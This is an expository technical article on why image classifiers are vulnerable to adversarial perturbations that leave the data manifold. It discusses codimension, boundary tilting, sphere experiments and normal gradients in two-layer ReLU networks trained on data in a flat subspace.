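# Sensitivity of learned representations to perturbations off the data manifold

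## Data manifolds, class separation and sensitivity: the terms and a small example

A neural network takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and each of its layers turns one list into another. The numbers a layer computes, called activations, are its representation of the input. Training a classifier adjusts the layers until inputs of different classes, such as cats and lorries, have clearly different representations. The trained classifier can make almost no errors on ordinary photographs, but it will often fail on a photograph of a cat after someone adds a faint, carefully chosen pattern. The photograph looks the same to a person, but the network's representation of it has moved a long way and the classifier now labels it "lorry".

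Some explanations for this failure are geometric. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, and training constrains the network only there. Most directions in the space lead out of that part, and the network's output may change sharply along them for reasons unrelated to whether the image shows a cat or a lorry. To test this explanation, we need to know whether a given change takes an input away from the data and how strongly the network responds when it does.

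### Where the data lie

An input made of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and n is its ambient dimension. Images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, have 28 by 28 grey pixels, so their ambient dimension is 784. Images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so their ambient dimension is 3,072. According to the manifold hypothesis, data of this sort lie on or near a manifold (a smooth, possibly curved surface) of far lower dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways the data vary, and the codimension is the ambient dimension minus the intrinsic dimension. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, so its codimension is 1 in a plane and 3,071 in the space of CIFAR-10 images.

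Nobody has proved the hypothesis for photographs, and Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) call it controversial in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They repeat two informal arguments for it. The first is that random pixel values almost never form a picture, so pictures must occupy very little of the space. The second is that small changes in contrast or brightness turn any picture into a close neighbour, which suggests a connected surface more than isolated points.

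The simplest measurement uses principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a dataset varies most and ranks them. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, needed 153 such directions to account for 95% of the variance of MNIST, and 216 for CIFAR-10, which is about 7% of the directions available in CIFAR-10. These figures probably overstate the intrinsic dimension, because the method only counts flat dimensions. A circle has one intrinsic dimension but needs two principal components, and a strongly curved surface can need many more. The other 5% of the variance is spread thinly over the remaining directions, where a classifier can still use it.

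Another way to estimate a dataset's dimension uses the distances from each point to its nearest neighbours. In a set of dimension d, the number of data points within a distance r of a given point grows roughly as r to the power d. Pope and colleagues used these distances to estimate 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 numbers per image. To check the method, they produced artificial dog pictures with an image generator, varying only ten of its internal settings, and the estimates settled near ten.

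Other methods give different estimates. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on the MNIST images of the digit 1 and got values from about 8 to about 85. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) estimated about 97 for all of MNIST, using a diffusion model (a kind of image generator). This spread is a problem for anyone who wants to know the intrinsic dimension, but it matters much less for the codimension, which for MNIST is 771 using the lowest of Pope and colleagues' upper figures and 687 using the diffusion estimate. In both cases, most directions at an MNIST image lead off the data.

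A data manifold can consist of several separate surfaces. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives each class its own manifold and defines the data manifold as their union. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) cites evidence that common image datasets look more like several disconnected manifolds, possibly of different dimensions, than like one.

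At any point on a manifold, the tangent directions run along the manifold, and the normal directions are orthogonal to every tangent direction. On the surface of a globe, north and east are tangent and straight up is normal. A perturbation of an input is on-manifold if the changed input stays on the data manifold, and off-manifold if it does not.

### Sensitivity, attacks and robust accuracy

Sensitivity is the amount by which an output or a representation changes per unit of change in the input. For a network f and a small perturbation ε, the standard approximation is

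f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + J ε,

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input coordinate. For sufficiently small perturbations the Jacobian therefore governs the stability of the prediction, which is why *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) adds its size to the training objective as a penalty. If the output is a single number, the Jacobian is the familiar gradient.

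Multiplication by J is linear, so one can split any small perturbation into a tangent part and a normal part and add up their effects. If two smooth networks give the same output at every point of the data manifold, their derivatives in tangent directions must agree, but their derivatives in normal directions can differ by any amount. Even unlimited data from the manifold would therefore not determine a network's derivatives in normal directions. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) found in experiments on image classifiers that the Jacobian varies drastically depending on how close the input is to the training data manifold.

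A steep gradient alone does not prove that a small change to the input will alter the decision, because the function may level off before the decision changes. Melamed and colleagues therefore treat a large gradient as a proxy for fragility and prove separately that harmful perturbations exist. Such a perturbation must move the input across the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the network's predicted class changes.

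*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" and reported that imperceptible, non-random changes to a test image could alter a network's prediction. Other networks, including ones trained on different examples, often misclassified the same altered images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define an adversarial example of size ε geometrically, as a point that lies within distance ε of one class's manifold but that the network assigns to another class. A robust classifier must therefore be correct throughout a tube around the data manifold, and this tube has the full dimension of the input space even when the manifold's dimension is much lower.

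Distance depends on the choice of norm. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, while the maximum norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. The usual maximum-norm limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by that amount produces a Euclidean distance of about 1.7.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within such a limit. This measurement can only overstate the true figure, because a better attack might find more failures. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, and Bunzel (2026) collected the leaderboard's results in *VanillaBench*. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models under the 8/255 limit classified 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% of attacked ones. The best ordinary classifier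 in the comparison reached 99.5% on clean images.

Nearly all the models on such leaderboards get their robustness from adversarial training, which replaces each training input with a copy perturbed to raise the loss and trains the network to label the copy correctly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used projected gradient descent to find these copies. This method repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss, then moves the result back within the allowed distance if it has gone too far. Networks that withstood this attack also withstood a wide range of other gradient-based attacks. The procedure does not refer to a manifold and follows the gradient whether its direction is tangent or normal to one.

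### Whether an orthogonal step leaves the data

Take the flat case, in which the data lie on a plane or a higher-dimensional linear subspace. Start at a data point x and add a vector v orthogonal to the subspace. For any other point y of the subspace, Pythagoras gives

‖x + v − y‖² = ‖x − y‖² + ‖v‖².

The right-hand side is smallest when y = x, so an orthogonal step v always moves the point exactly ‖v‖ away from the subspace. The same equation shows why Melamed and colleagues regard label changes in these directions as especially undesirable. The step increases the distance to every real example, including those of the other class, so the new label can't be justified by a closer resemblance to that class.

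When the manifold is curved, a longer step along the normal can end closer to the data. On a circle of radius 1, a point that moves inward along the normal by 0.5 is still nearest to its starting point, 0.5 away. After moving 1, it is at the centre, equally far from every point of the circle. Past the centre it gets closer to the circle again, and after moving 2 it reaches the opposite side, back on the data, whereas a point that moves outward never returns to the circle.

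The limit is the manifold's reach, which Aamari, Kim and colleagues (2017) define in *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* as the largest distance such that any point closer than this to the manifold has a unique nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, and a flat subspace has infinite reach. A normal step shorter than the reach leaves the manifold by its full length, because the nearest point is still the one where the step began. A step longer than the reach may still lead away from the manifold, but not necessarily by its full length.

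Tight curvature lowers the reach, and so do bottlenecks, where distant parts of the manifold pass close to each other. Two parallel lines 2 apart have no curvature at all, yet their reach is 1, and if they carry different classes then a normal step of length 2 from one line turns an example of one class into a perfectly good example of the other. A network ought to change its answer there. The reach is also a worst case over the whole manifold. *Local criteria for triangulation of manifolds* (2018) defines a local version, measured from a single point in the normal directions, and notes that it can vary by orders of magnitude from place to place. (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use "reach" differently, for the distance from the data to any chosen set, such as a decision boundary.)

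Tangent steps behave in the opposite way. They leave a curved manifold too, but slowly. On a sphere of radius R, a straight step of length t along a tangent ends at a distance √(R² + t²) from the centre, so it has left the sphere by

√(R² + t²) − R ≈ t²/(2R)

when t is small compared with R. With R = 1 and t = 0.1 that is 0.005, whereas a normal step of the same length leaves the sphere by 0.1, twenty times as far. A similar rule holds on any smooth manifold. The formula with which Aamari and colleagues estimate the reach implies that a manifold strays from its tangent plane at a point by at most s²/(2τ) at distance s from that point, where τ is the reach. For small perturbations, then, "tangent" and "on-manifold" come to nearly the same thing, and so do "normal" and "off-manifold". For perturbations comparable to the reach, the angle at which an attack sets out no longer settles where it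 ends up.

### Data with thickness

Real measurements contain noise in all directions. Suppose clean images lie exactly on a manifold and a camera adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 3,000 normal directions. Squared errors add up, so a typical image lies about 0.01 × √3,000 ≈ 0.55 from the manifold, and almost none lie much closer. A viewer can't see this noise, but 0.55 exceeds 0.5, the Euclidean limit that RobustBench sets for attacks on CIFAR-10.

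An attack of length 0.5 can move an image outside the range of the data. If all of that length lies in one normal direction, the shift is fifty standard deviations of the noise in that direction, which no real image would show, yet the distance from the manifold rises only from 0.55 to about 0.74. When the data is thick around the manifold, being off the manifold is a matter of degree, and the variance of the data along the attack's direction measures it better than the total distance does.

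Thickness also limits what samples can establish about a manifold. Choi (2026), in *Manifold Hypothesis*, shows that repeated noisy measurements can, under stated conditions, certify that a smooth manifold lies close to the data, but not that the data lie exactly on one. The margin of error contains a term that grows with the square root of the ambient dimension, for the same reason as the 0.55 above. Noise also inflates dimension estimates. Pope and colleagues deliberately raised the dimension of real image datasets by adding random noise. *3L-D* (2026) reports estimates that differed across six light levels in a set of photographs, and attributes the differences to noise rather than to separate underlying structures.

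### A separator that tilts away from the data

Perfect separation of the classes places very little restriction on sensitivity across the data, and two points in a plane are enough to show it. Let one class consist of the point (1, 0) and the other of the point (−1, 0). All the variation in the data is in the coordinate x₁. Classify by the sign of

x₁ + 10x₂.

The score is 1 at the first point and −1 at the second, so it separates the classes perfectly. Along the data, the boundary is 1 away from either point and the other class is 2 away. A step of 0.1 across the data, from (1, 0) to (1, −0.1), brings the score to 1 − 1 = 0, which is on the boundary, and any further step in that direction changes the class. The gradient is (1, 10), so the sensitivity is 1 along the data and 10 across them. If the 10 were 1,000, both points would keep the same scores, but the boundary would be within 0.001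 of each.

Tanay and Griffin (2016) proposed this mechanism in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. Their reference classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearer mean, which in the example depends only on the sign of x₁. They measure the strength of a classifier's adversarial examples by the angle between its weights and those of the reference classifier. For x₁ + 10x₂, the angle is about 84 degrees, out of a maximum of 90. They prove that tilting a linear boundary along a direction in which the data have no variance changes no classifications, as long as the tilt stays below 90 degrees. Even when the data have a little variance in that direction, tilting can change very few classifications. With a variance of 1 along the data and one millionth across them, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees reclassifies only 0.2% of the points.

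Thickness gives little protection in the two-point example. Noise of standard deviation 0.01 in x₂ makes the score x₁ + 10x₂ fluctuate by 0.1 around 1 or −1, so errors remain practically impossible. Even if training tolerated no more than one error in a thousand, the boundary could lie as close as about three standard deviations, or 0.03, to the clean point. Noise in 3,000 such directions would move a typical point 0.55 from the manifold, but would force the boundary only 0.03 away in any one direction.

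This also explains why random noise tends to have little effect on networks. The two-dimensional picture is misleading here, as Tanay and Griffin point out, because in a plane a random step has a fair chance of going towards the boundary. With 3,000 normal directions and a single steep one, a random step has to be about 5.5 long before its typical component in the steep direction reaches 0.1, while an attacker who knows the gradient needs a step of only 0.1.

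Tanay and Griffin offered tilting as a replacement for an earlier account, associated with *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. On that account, linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples, because small changes to every pixel in the direction of its weight add up to a large change in the score. Tanay and Griffin reply that the score itself also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio of the change to the score stays the same. When they enlarged MNIST images from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, the perturbations needed to fool it looked just as conspicuous as before. They also built a dataset on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Half of each image is noise and the other half is plain black or plain white. Changing the classifier's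 answer requires changing the colour of the plain half, which produces a real member of the other class.

These are good objections to the claim that high dimension and linearity suffice. They do not show that tilting happens in deep networks, whose boundaries are curved, and the two-point example does not explain why training would give x₂ a weight of 10 when 0 would do. For linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. In their experiments, the boundary could tilt under weak regularisation (a weak penalty on large weights), and very strong regularisation brought it back towards the nearest-mean classifier. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) adds the conjecture that adversarial training works by removing tilt along low-variance directions. If so, successful attacks on adversarially trained networks should run measurably closer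 to the data than attacks on ordinary ones.

### The manifold of inputs and the geometry of representations

Researchers also speak of manifolds inside the network. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, describes representations as points on manifolds of their own, with a dimension well below the number of activations, in part because a classifier can discard any variation that does not help to tell the classes apart. A network with simple, low-dimensional representations can still be sensitive to unusual inputs, as the two-point example shows. If we treat the score x₁ + 10x₂ as a one-number representation, the data have only two representations, 1 and −1. Yet the input (1, −0.2), which lies off the data manifold, has the representation 1 − 2 = −1, identical to that of a genuine member of the other class. An input off the data manifold can therefore have a representation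 that is still on the representation manifold. The same can happen in networks in neural collapse, the late stage of training at which the last-layer features of each class shrink to a single point.

The shape that representations form over the data depends on how the network's Jacobian acts on movements along the input manifold, not on movements normal to it. The usual measurements of that shape are also not very reliable. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next in a network whose layers are Lipschitz, meaning that they stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. Most standard layers are Lipschitz. Yet common estimates of the dimension rise in the early layers of both image classifiers and language models, so they cannot track the true dimension, even with a constant bias. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect how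 widely the variance spreads over linear directions.

A language model's inputs are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so finite texts can produce only a countable set of activations, which has dimension zero. A "low-dimensional manifold" of hidden activations therefore has to mean a smooth surface near which those points gather. An experimenter who alters an activation directly can push it off that surface without changing the input, whereas an attacker who alters an image can affect activations only through the layers before them.

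## Circles, planes and spheres: the number of directions that leave the data

The two-point example had only one direction leaving the data, while images have hundreds or thousands. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that this number, the codimension, is a key source of adversarial examples. Because the exact manifold of photographs is unknown, they tested the idea on artificial data with a known manifold and a codimension they could set.

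The CIRCLES dataset consists of two concentric circles in a plane, one for each class, with radii 1 and 3. Adding coordinates that are zero for every data point raises the codimension, so 499 extra coordinates give a codimension of 500. The PLANES dataset consists of two parallel square sheets, 20 wide and 2 apart, with extra coordinates added in the same way.

In both datasets, a classifier can resist every attack shorter than 1 if its boundary is the decision axis, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's term for the set of points equally close to both classes. For PLANES this is the hyperplane halfway between the two classes, and for CIRCLES it is all points at radius 2. Neither boundary depends on the extra coordinates, so adding them does not make the task itself harder.

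### Covering the neighbourhood of the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell study an idealised form of adversarial training that always succeeds inside a ball around each training point but may do anything outside the balls. They compare the volume of the balls with the volume of the tube around the manifold. If the manifold has intrinsic dimension k, codimension c and k-dimensional volume V, then N balls of radius ε cover at most about

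(2π/c)^(k/2) × N ε^k / V

of a tube with the same radius. With a fixed number of training points, this fraction goes to zero as the codimension grows. PLANES has 225 training points on each sheet, so balls of radius 1 cover at most 3.5% of the tube in codimension 100 and 0.7% in codimension 500.

The theorem is correct, but it depends heavily on the balls and the tube having the same radius. When the codimension is high, nearly all of a tube's volume lies just under its surface. In codimension 100, less than 0.003% of the volume lies within nine tenths of the radius from the data manifold. Balls centred on the training points reach the outermost layer only directly above those points, so they miss most of the volume even when they cover everything closer to the manifold.

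Suppose we only want protection against attacks up to length 0.9, and the balls still have radius 1. If a point is at height h above a flat sheet and its nearest training point is a distance s away along the sheet, the distance between the two points is √(h² + s²). The balls therefore cover the whole tube of radius 0.9 as long as s never exceeds about 0.44, whatever the codimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use the same calculation in another proof, and note that their sampling requirements grow with the intrinsic dimension, not the ambient one. So idealised adversarial training needs more data in higher codimension only if it has to protect against attacks up to the full radius of its balls.

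They also study the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. On two parallel flat sheets of dimension k, idealised adversarial training needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as this classifier to reach the same robustness. This minimum factor is 2 for PLANES and about 1,000 if k is 20. The nearest-neighbour classifier needs fewer examples because a step orthogonal to all the data does not change which training point is nearest, so the extra coordinates do not affect its output.

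### What trained networks did

For CIRCLES, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 units on 1,000 points from each circle, and averaged the results over 20 retrainings. They attacked the networks with a single step along the gradient of the loss, and with repeated smaller steps. Robustness to both attacks fell steadily as the codimension rose. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled the same attacked points almost perfectly.

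A simple explanation for this is that a weight gets no training signal if it multiplies a coordinate that is zero in every example, so it keeps its random starting value. Gaps between balls can't explain the result, because these networks had no adversarial training and 1,000 points cover a circle very densely.

The PLANES experiment used adversarial training with balls of radius 1. Attacks shorter than 1 still succeeded, and the length needed fell as the codimension rose. The test was hard because the test points were at the centers of the grid squares, at distance 1 from the nearest training points. The balls only just touch these points, so they don't guarantee correct classification around them in any codimension. The experiment therefore measures how well the network generalizes to the gaps between the balls.

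Larger training sets helped, mostly in low codimension. In the largest, with 6,498 points, every point of the sheets was within 0.25 of a training point, and idealised adversarial training would have resisted every attack up to length 0.97. The networks were still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points. Any failure well below 0.97 would mean that real adversarial training had not met the assumptions of the idealised version. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found a sign of this in a two-dimensional version of PLANES, where the trained network's loss was almost flat around the data. Projected gradient descent, the attack used in training, made little progress there, but attacks that do not depend on the size of the gradient did better.

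On MNIST, changes of up to 0.5 per pixel reduced an adversarially trained network to 0% accuracy, while the nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% on the same images. This is weak evidence that the nearest-neighbour classifier is robust, because the attack targeted the network, which was trained only for changes of up to 0.3. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.5 can turn every digit into the same grey square, which no classifier can label correctly for more than one class. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell could fool the nearest-neighbour classifier when they attacked it directly, although the altered images began to look like digits of the new class.

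A follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019), replaces the ball around each training point with the point's Voronoi cell, the region closer to that point than to any other. When the training points are dense, these cells are long in the normal directions. The paper reports a significant improvement over the best previous robustness on MNIST and competitive results on CIFAR-10.

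### Random directions are nearly normal too

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the angle between each one-step attack on CIRCLES and the normal space, the set of all normal directions at the starting point. Nearly all the attacks were within 20 degrees of this space in every codimension tested. They conclude that adversarial perturbations are well aligned with the normal space.

A random vector would often pass the same test. Only one direction is tangent to a circle, and a random vector in 501 dimensions has a very small component in that direction. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the general rule: in n dimensions, a random vector is about √(n/k) times as long as its projection onto a k-dimensional manifold. For a circle, a typical random vector is therefore about 17 degrees from the normal space in codimension 10 and less than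 3 degrees in codimension 500. The table compares the measured attacks with the exact probabilities for random vectors.

| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of the normal space | Random vectors within 10° | Random vectors within 20° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% | 22% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% | 72% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% | 99.96% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% | more than 99.99% |

In codimensions 1 and 10, the attacks are much closer to normal than random vectors are. In codimension 100 the difference is only four percentage points, and in codimension 500 the attacks are farther from normal than random vectors. About 7% of the attacks there are more than 10 degrees from normal, compared with roughly one random vector in ten thousand. This may be because a network of this type is piecewise linear. Three straight sides are enough to separate the circles, and along each side the gradient keeps the same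 direction while the normal to the circle turns.

Even in low codimension, the angle between an attack and the normal space is hard to interpret, because that space includes the radial direction, which leads straight to the other class. A perfect classifier with its boundary at radius 2 has a purely radial gradient, so every one-step attack on it would lie at 0 degrees from the normal space. In codimension 1 the radial direction is the only normal direction, so the 88% mostly shows that the networks had learned roughly the right boundary. Testing whether attacks exploit the extra coordinates would require measuring the radial part of each attack separately from the rest of its normal part.

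The angles therefore add little evidence that codimension matters, but this problem does not affect the evidence from the loss of robustness. The correct boundary is at distance 1 from the data in every codimension, and the datasets differ only in how many coordinates are always zero. Networks became easier to fool as that number grew.

### Spheres with one normal direction

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found fragile networks on data with codimension 1. Their two classes are concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Each sphere has intrinsic dimension 499, so the only normal direction at any point is the radial one. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million different points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

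The search for errors on the data manifold used projected gradient descent and rescaled the point after every step to its original distance from the centre, so every point in the search belonged to the starting class. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

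This proves that an adversarial example can lie on the data manifold, but not that errors on the manifold are the nearest ones, because the search was restricted to the manifold. The spheres are only 0.3 apart, so even a perfect classifier with its boundary halfway between them changes its prediction after a radial step of 0.15.

Gilmer and colleagues varied the dimension while keeping the codimension at 1. In 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7, while in lower dimensions their search found no errors. High codimension is therefore not necessary for this kind of fragility.

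They explain it with a bound that holds for any classifier. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

z(μ)/√n,

where z(μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed variable exceeds with probability μ. For a given error rate, the errors are as far away as possible on average when they all lie in one cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. But each coordinate of a random point on the sphere has a standard deviation of only 1/√n, which is 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Nearly all points lie close to the equator, and even a small cap has to begin close to it too.

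With an error rate of 1%, the bound is 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises it only to 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on anywhere from 1,000 examples to an unlimited supply, and found average distances close to the bound wherever the networks made enough errors to measure. The network that made no errors in 20 million trials had a distance of 0.18, somewhat worse than the 0.23 that the bound allows.

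One of the three designs squares its hidden activations, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid that can be checked exactly. The network classifies every point correctly only if the coefficient for each of the 500 axes lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, well over half of the coefficients were outside that range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point spreads its length over all the axes, so the effects of the wrong coefficients average out, while an attacker can move the point towards the worst axis. When Gilmer and colleagues started this network from a perfect solution and continued training, the average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

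Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that these spheres are under-sampled. Their objection is reasonable, because even with 25 million training points on each sphere, a new point on the inner sphere is typically about 1.2 from the nearest training point, four times the gap between the classes. But the nearest-neighbour classifier would also fail with data this sparse. For a typical point on the outer sphere, the closest training point on the inner sphere is about 1.4 away and the closest on its own sphere about 1.6 away, so the classifier would misclassify almost the whole outer sphere even without adversarial perturbations. Its robustness on CIRCLES and PLANES depends on dense sampling, and the number of points required grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension.

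The bound for spheres does not transfer directly to images, because MNIST varies much more in some directions than in others, whereas a sphere varies equally in all of them. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of MNIST images and is on average 6.59 away from a random image. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, so the error rate alone does not force errors to be that close. Gilmer and colleagues also placed an error set along a direction in which the images hardly vary. This set contained only 0.01% of the images but was on average 0.084 away. Errors in low-variance directions can therefore be both very rare and very near, as with the tilted boundary.

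### Larger images

Comparisons of attacks across dimensions depend on how one measures the attacks' size. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that for concentric spheres, the best boundary against maximum-norm attacks is a poor one against Euclidean attacks, and that it gets worse as the dimension grows. For spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, their formula shows that this boundary comes within a Euclidean distance of 0.033 of the inner sphere, while the best boundary against Euclidean attacks stays 0.15 away everywhere.

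*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) raised the ambient dimension of MNIST by adding plain grey borders to the images. The borders leave the Euclidean distance between any two images unchanged and carry no information about the digit. As the border widened, a convolutional network became easier to fool with Euclidean attacks, until the effect levelled off. This is good evidence that extra dimensions alone can make a network more vulnerable, although a wider border also changes how the network processes the image.

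They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in photographs at three resolutions. Between 64 and 320 pixels per side, the ambient dimension rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 21 to 23. With the same limit on the change to each colour value, the networks lost more accuracy at higher resolution.

Haldar and colleagues ran a simulation with the ambient dimension fixed at 2,000. As they raised the intrinsic dimension, and so lowered the codimension, the networks became more robust. However, the centres of the clusters also moved further apart, which would make the classes easier to separate robustly regardless of the codimension.

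Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, ran a much larger comparison. They reduced images of vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated scenes to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels per side, and trained 192 networks with four architectures and several defences. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this figure fell from the smallest images to the largest by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the AI-generated scenes.

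By this measure, attacks get easier as images grow. But the largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest, so the total Euclidean length of these attacks rose by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.7. The change per pixel is the more sensible measure here, because enlarging two images also increases the distance between them. Relative to that distance, the attacks became 2.4 to 4.8 times smaller.

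Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the architecture of the networks. Several theorems similar to the bound for spheres show that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions if each class is spread fairly evenly over the input space. But the researchers drew a box around each class and found that its estimated volume shrank at least exponentially as the dimension grew. Classes this compact could in principle have a robust classifier if they are far enough apart, so those theorems cannot explain the trend.

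Their results count against the explanation that larger images are easier to attack because the network has more inputs. One of the four architectures, based on the image encoder CLIP, resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, so its network has the same number of inputs whatever the original image size. Without any defence, the change per pixel needed to fool it on food images still fell by a factor of 6.5 from the smallest size to the largest.

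## A two-layer network trained on data in a flat subspace

In the CIRCLES experiment, networks became easier to fool as more coordinates were fixed at zero in every example. Melamed and colleagues explain this kind of effect mathematically for a two-layer network whose training data lie in a flat subspace. Their proof relies mainly on the fact that gradient descent cannot change the component of a weight vector orthogonal to that subspace.

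Their network takes an input x with d coordinates, passes it through m hidden neurons and produces one score,

N(x) = u₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + uₘ max(0, wₘ·x).

The vector wᵢ holds the weights that connect neuron i to the input, and the number uᵢ is that neuron's weight in the score. The function max(0, z) is called ReLU. Neuron i is active if wᵢ·x is positive; otherwise it contributes nothing to the score. The sign of the score is the predicted class.

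Before training, the entries of every wᵢ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1/d, a standard choice. Each uᵢ is 1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability. Training adjusts the wᵢ by gradient descent and keeps the uᵢ fixed. The loss for each example is log(1 + e^(−q)), where q is the score times the correct label (1 or −1). All the training inputs lie in a linear subspace P of dimension d − ℓ, so every point has the same ℓ normal directions.

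### Weights that training never changes

The derivative of the score with respect to wᵢ is uᵢx if neuron i is active and zero if it is inactive. Both are multiples of x, so both lie in P. The gradient of the loss over any set of training examples is a weighted sum of such vectors, so it lies in P too. We can write wᵢ as the sum of a part inside P and a part normal to P, ŵᵢ. Gradient descent changes only the part inside P, so ŵᵢ stays at its random starting value.

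ŵᵢ has no effect on the network's output for any training example, because ŵᵢ·x is zero for every x in P. But adding a perturbation v normal to P changes the input to neuron i by ŵᵢ·v, which is random. Earlier work proved that certain networks with random weights have adversarial examples close to any input. Melamed and colleagues point out that these theorems need not apply after training, because trained networks are not random. In their setting, however, ŵᵢ is still random after training.

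In *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, He, Tsai and Ward (2022) had already proved that the normal part of the first layer stays fixed in ReLU networks of any depth, even if training adjusts every layer. They illustrated this with an MNIST classifier that was 98.14% accurate on test images. They altered the first layer's weights along the direction in which MNIST images vary least, where the variance is zero up to rounding error. This changed the network's output for an image of a 2 only when they also moved the image in that direction.

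The argument relies on plain gradient descent, with each step using either all the data or a random batch. Adam, a popular variant, rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. This can move a vector out of P unless P is aligned with the coordinate axes, as it is in CIRCLES.

### The size of the normal gradient

At an input x₀ in P where k of the m neurons are active, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active neurons, so its normal part is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the same neurons. The vectors ŵᵢ did not affect training or which neurons are active at x₀, so they are still independent of each other and of everything else. Each uᵢŵᵢ has ℓ random entries with variance 1/(md), so the sum of k of them has an average squared length of kℓ/(md).

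Melamed and colleagues turn this average into two bounds. The length of the normal gradient is at least

√(kℓ/(2md))

under the standard initialisation, and at most

β√(2kℓ/m)

if the starting weights have standard deviation β. Each bound fails with a probability of at most e^(−ℓ/16). The standard initialisation has β = 1/√d, which makes the upper bound exactly twice the lower one.

For example, let d be 784, as for MNIST images, and let the data fill a 32-dimensional subspace, so that ℓ is 752. If half the neurons are active, the normal gradient has a length between 0.49 and 0.98, typically 0.69. The chance that the length falls outside this range is about 4 in 10²¹.

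The bounds do not depend on the number of training examples or their labels. A million more examples from P would not change the normal gradient. The slope in any single normal direction is only about 0.025, but the gradient is large because there are 752 of these directions. A random normal step of length 1 therefore changes the score by about 0.025, while a step of the same length along the normal gradient changes it by 0.69.

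The lower bound depends on the dimensions only through the ratio ℓ/d, so it soon levels off as the codimension grows. In CIRCLES, this ratio rises from 0.82 at codimension 10 to 0.996 at codimension 500, which raises the bound by only 10%. The bound can therefore account for a loss of robustness when the first few extra coordinates are added, but not by itself for the further loss between codimensions 10 and 500.

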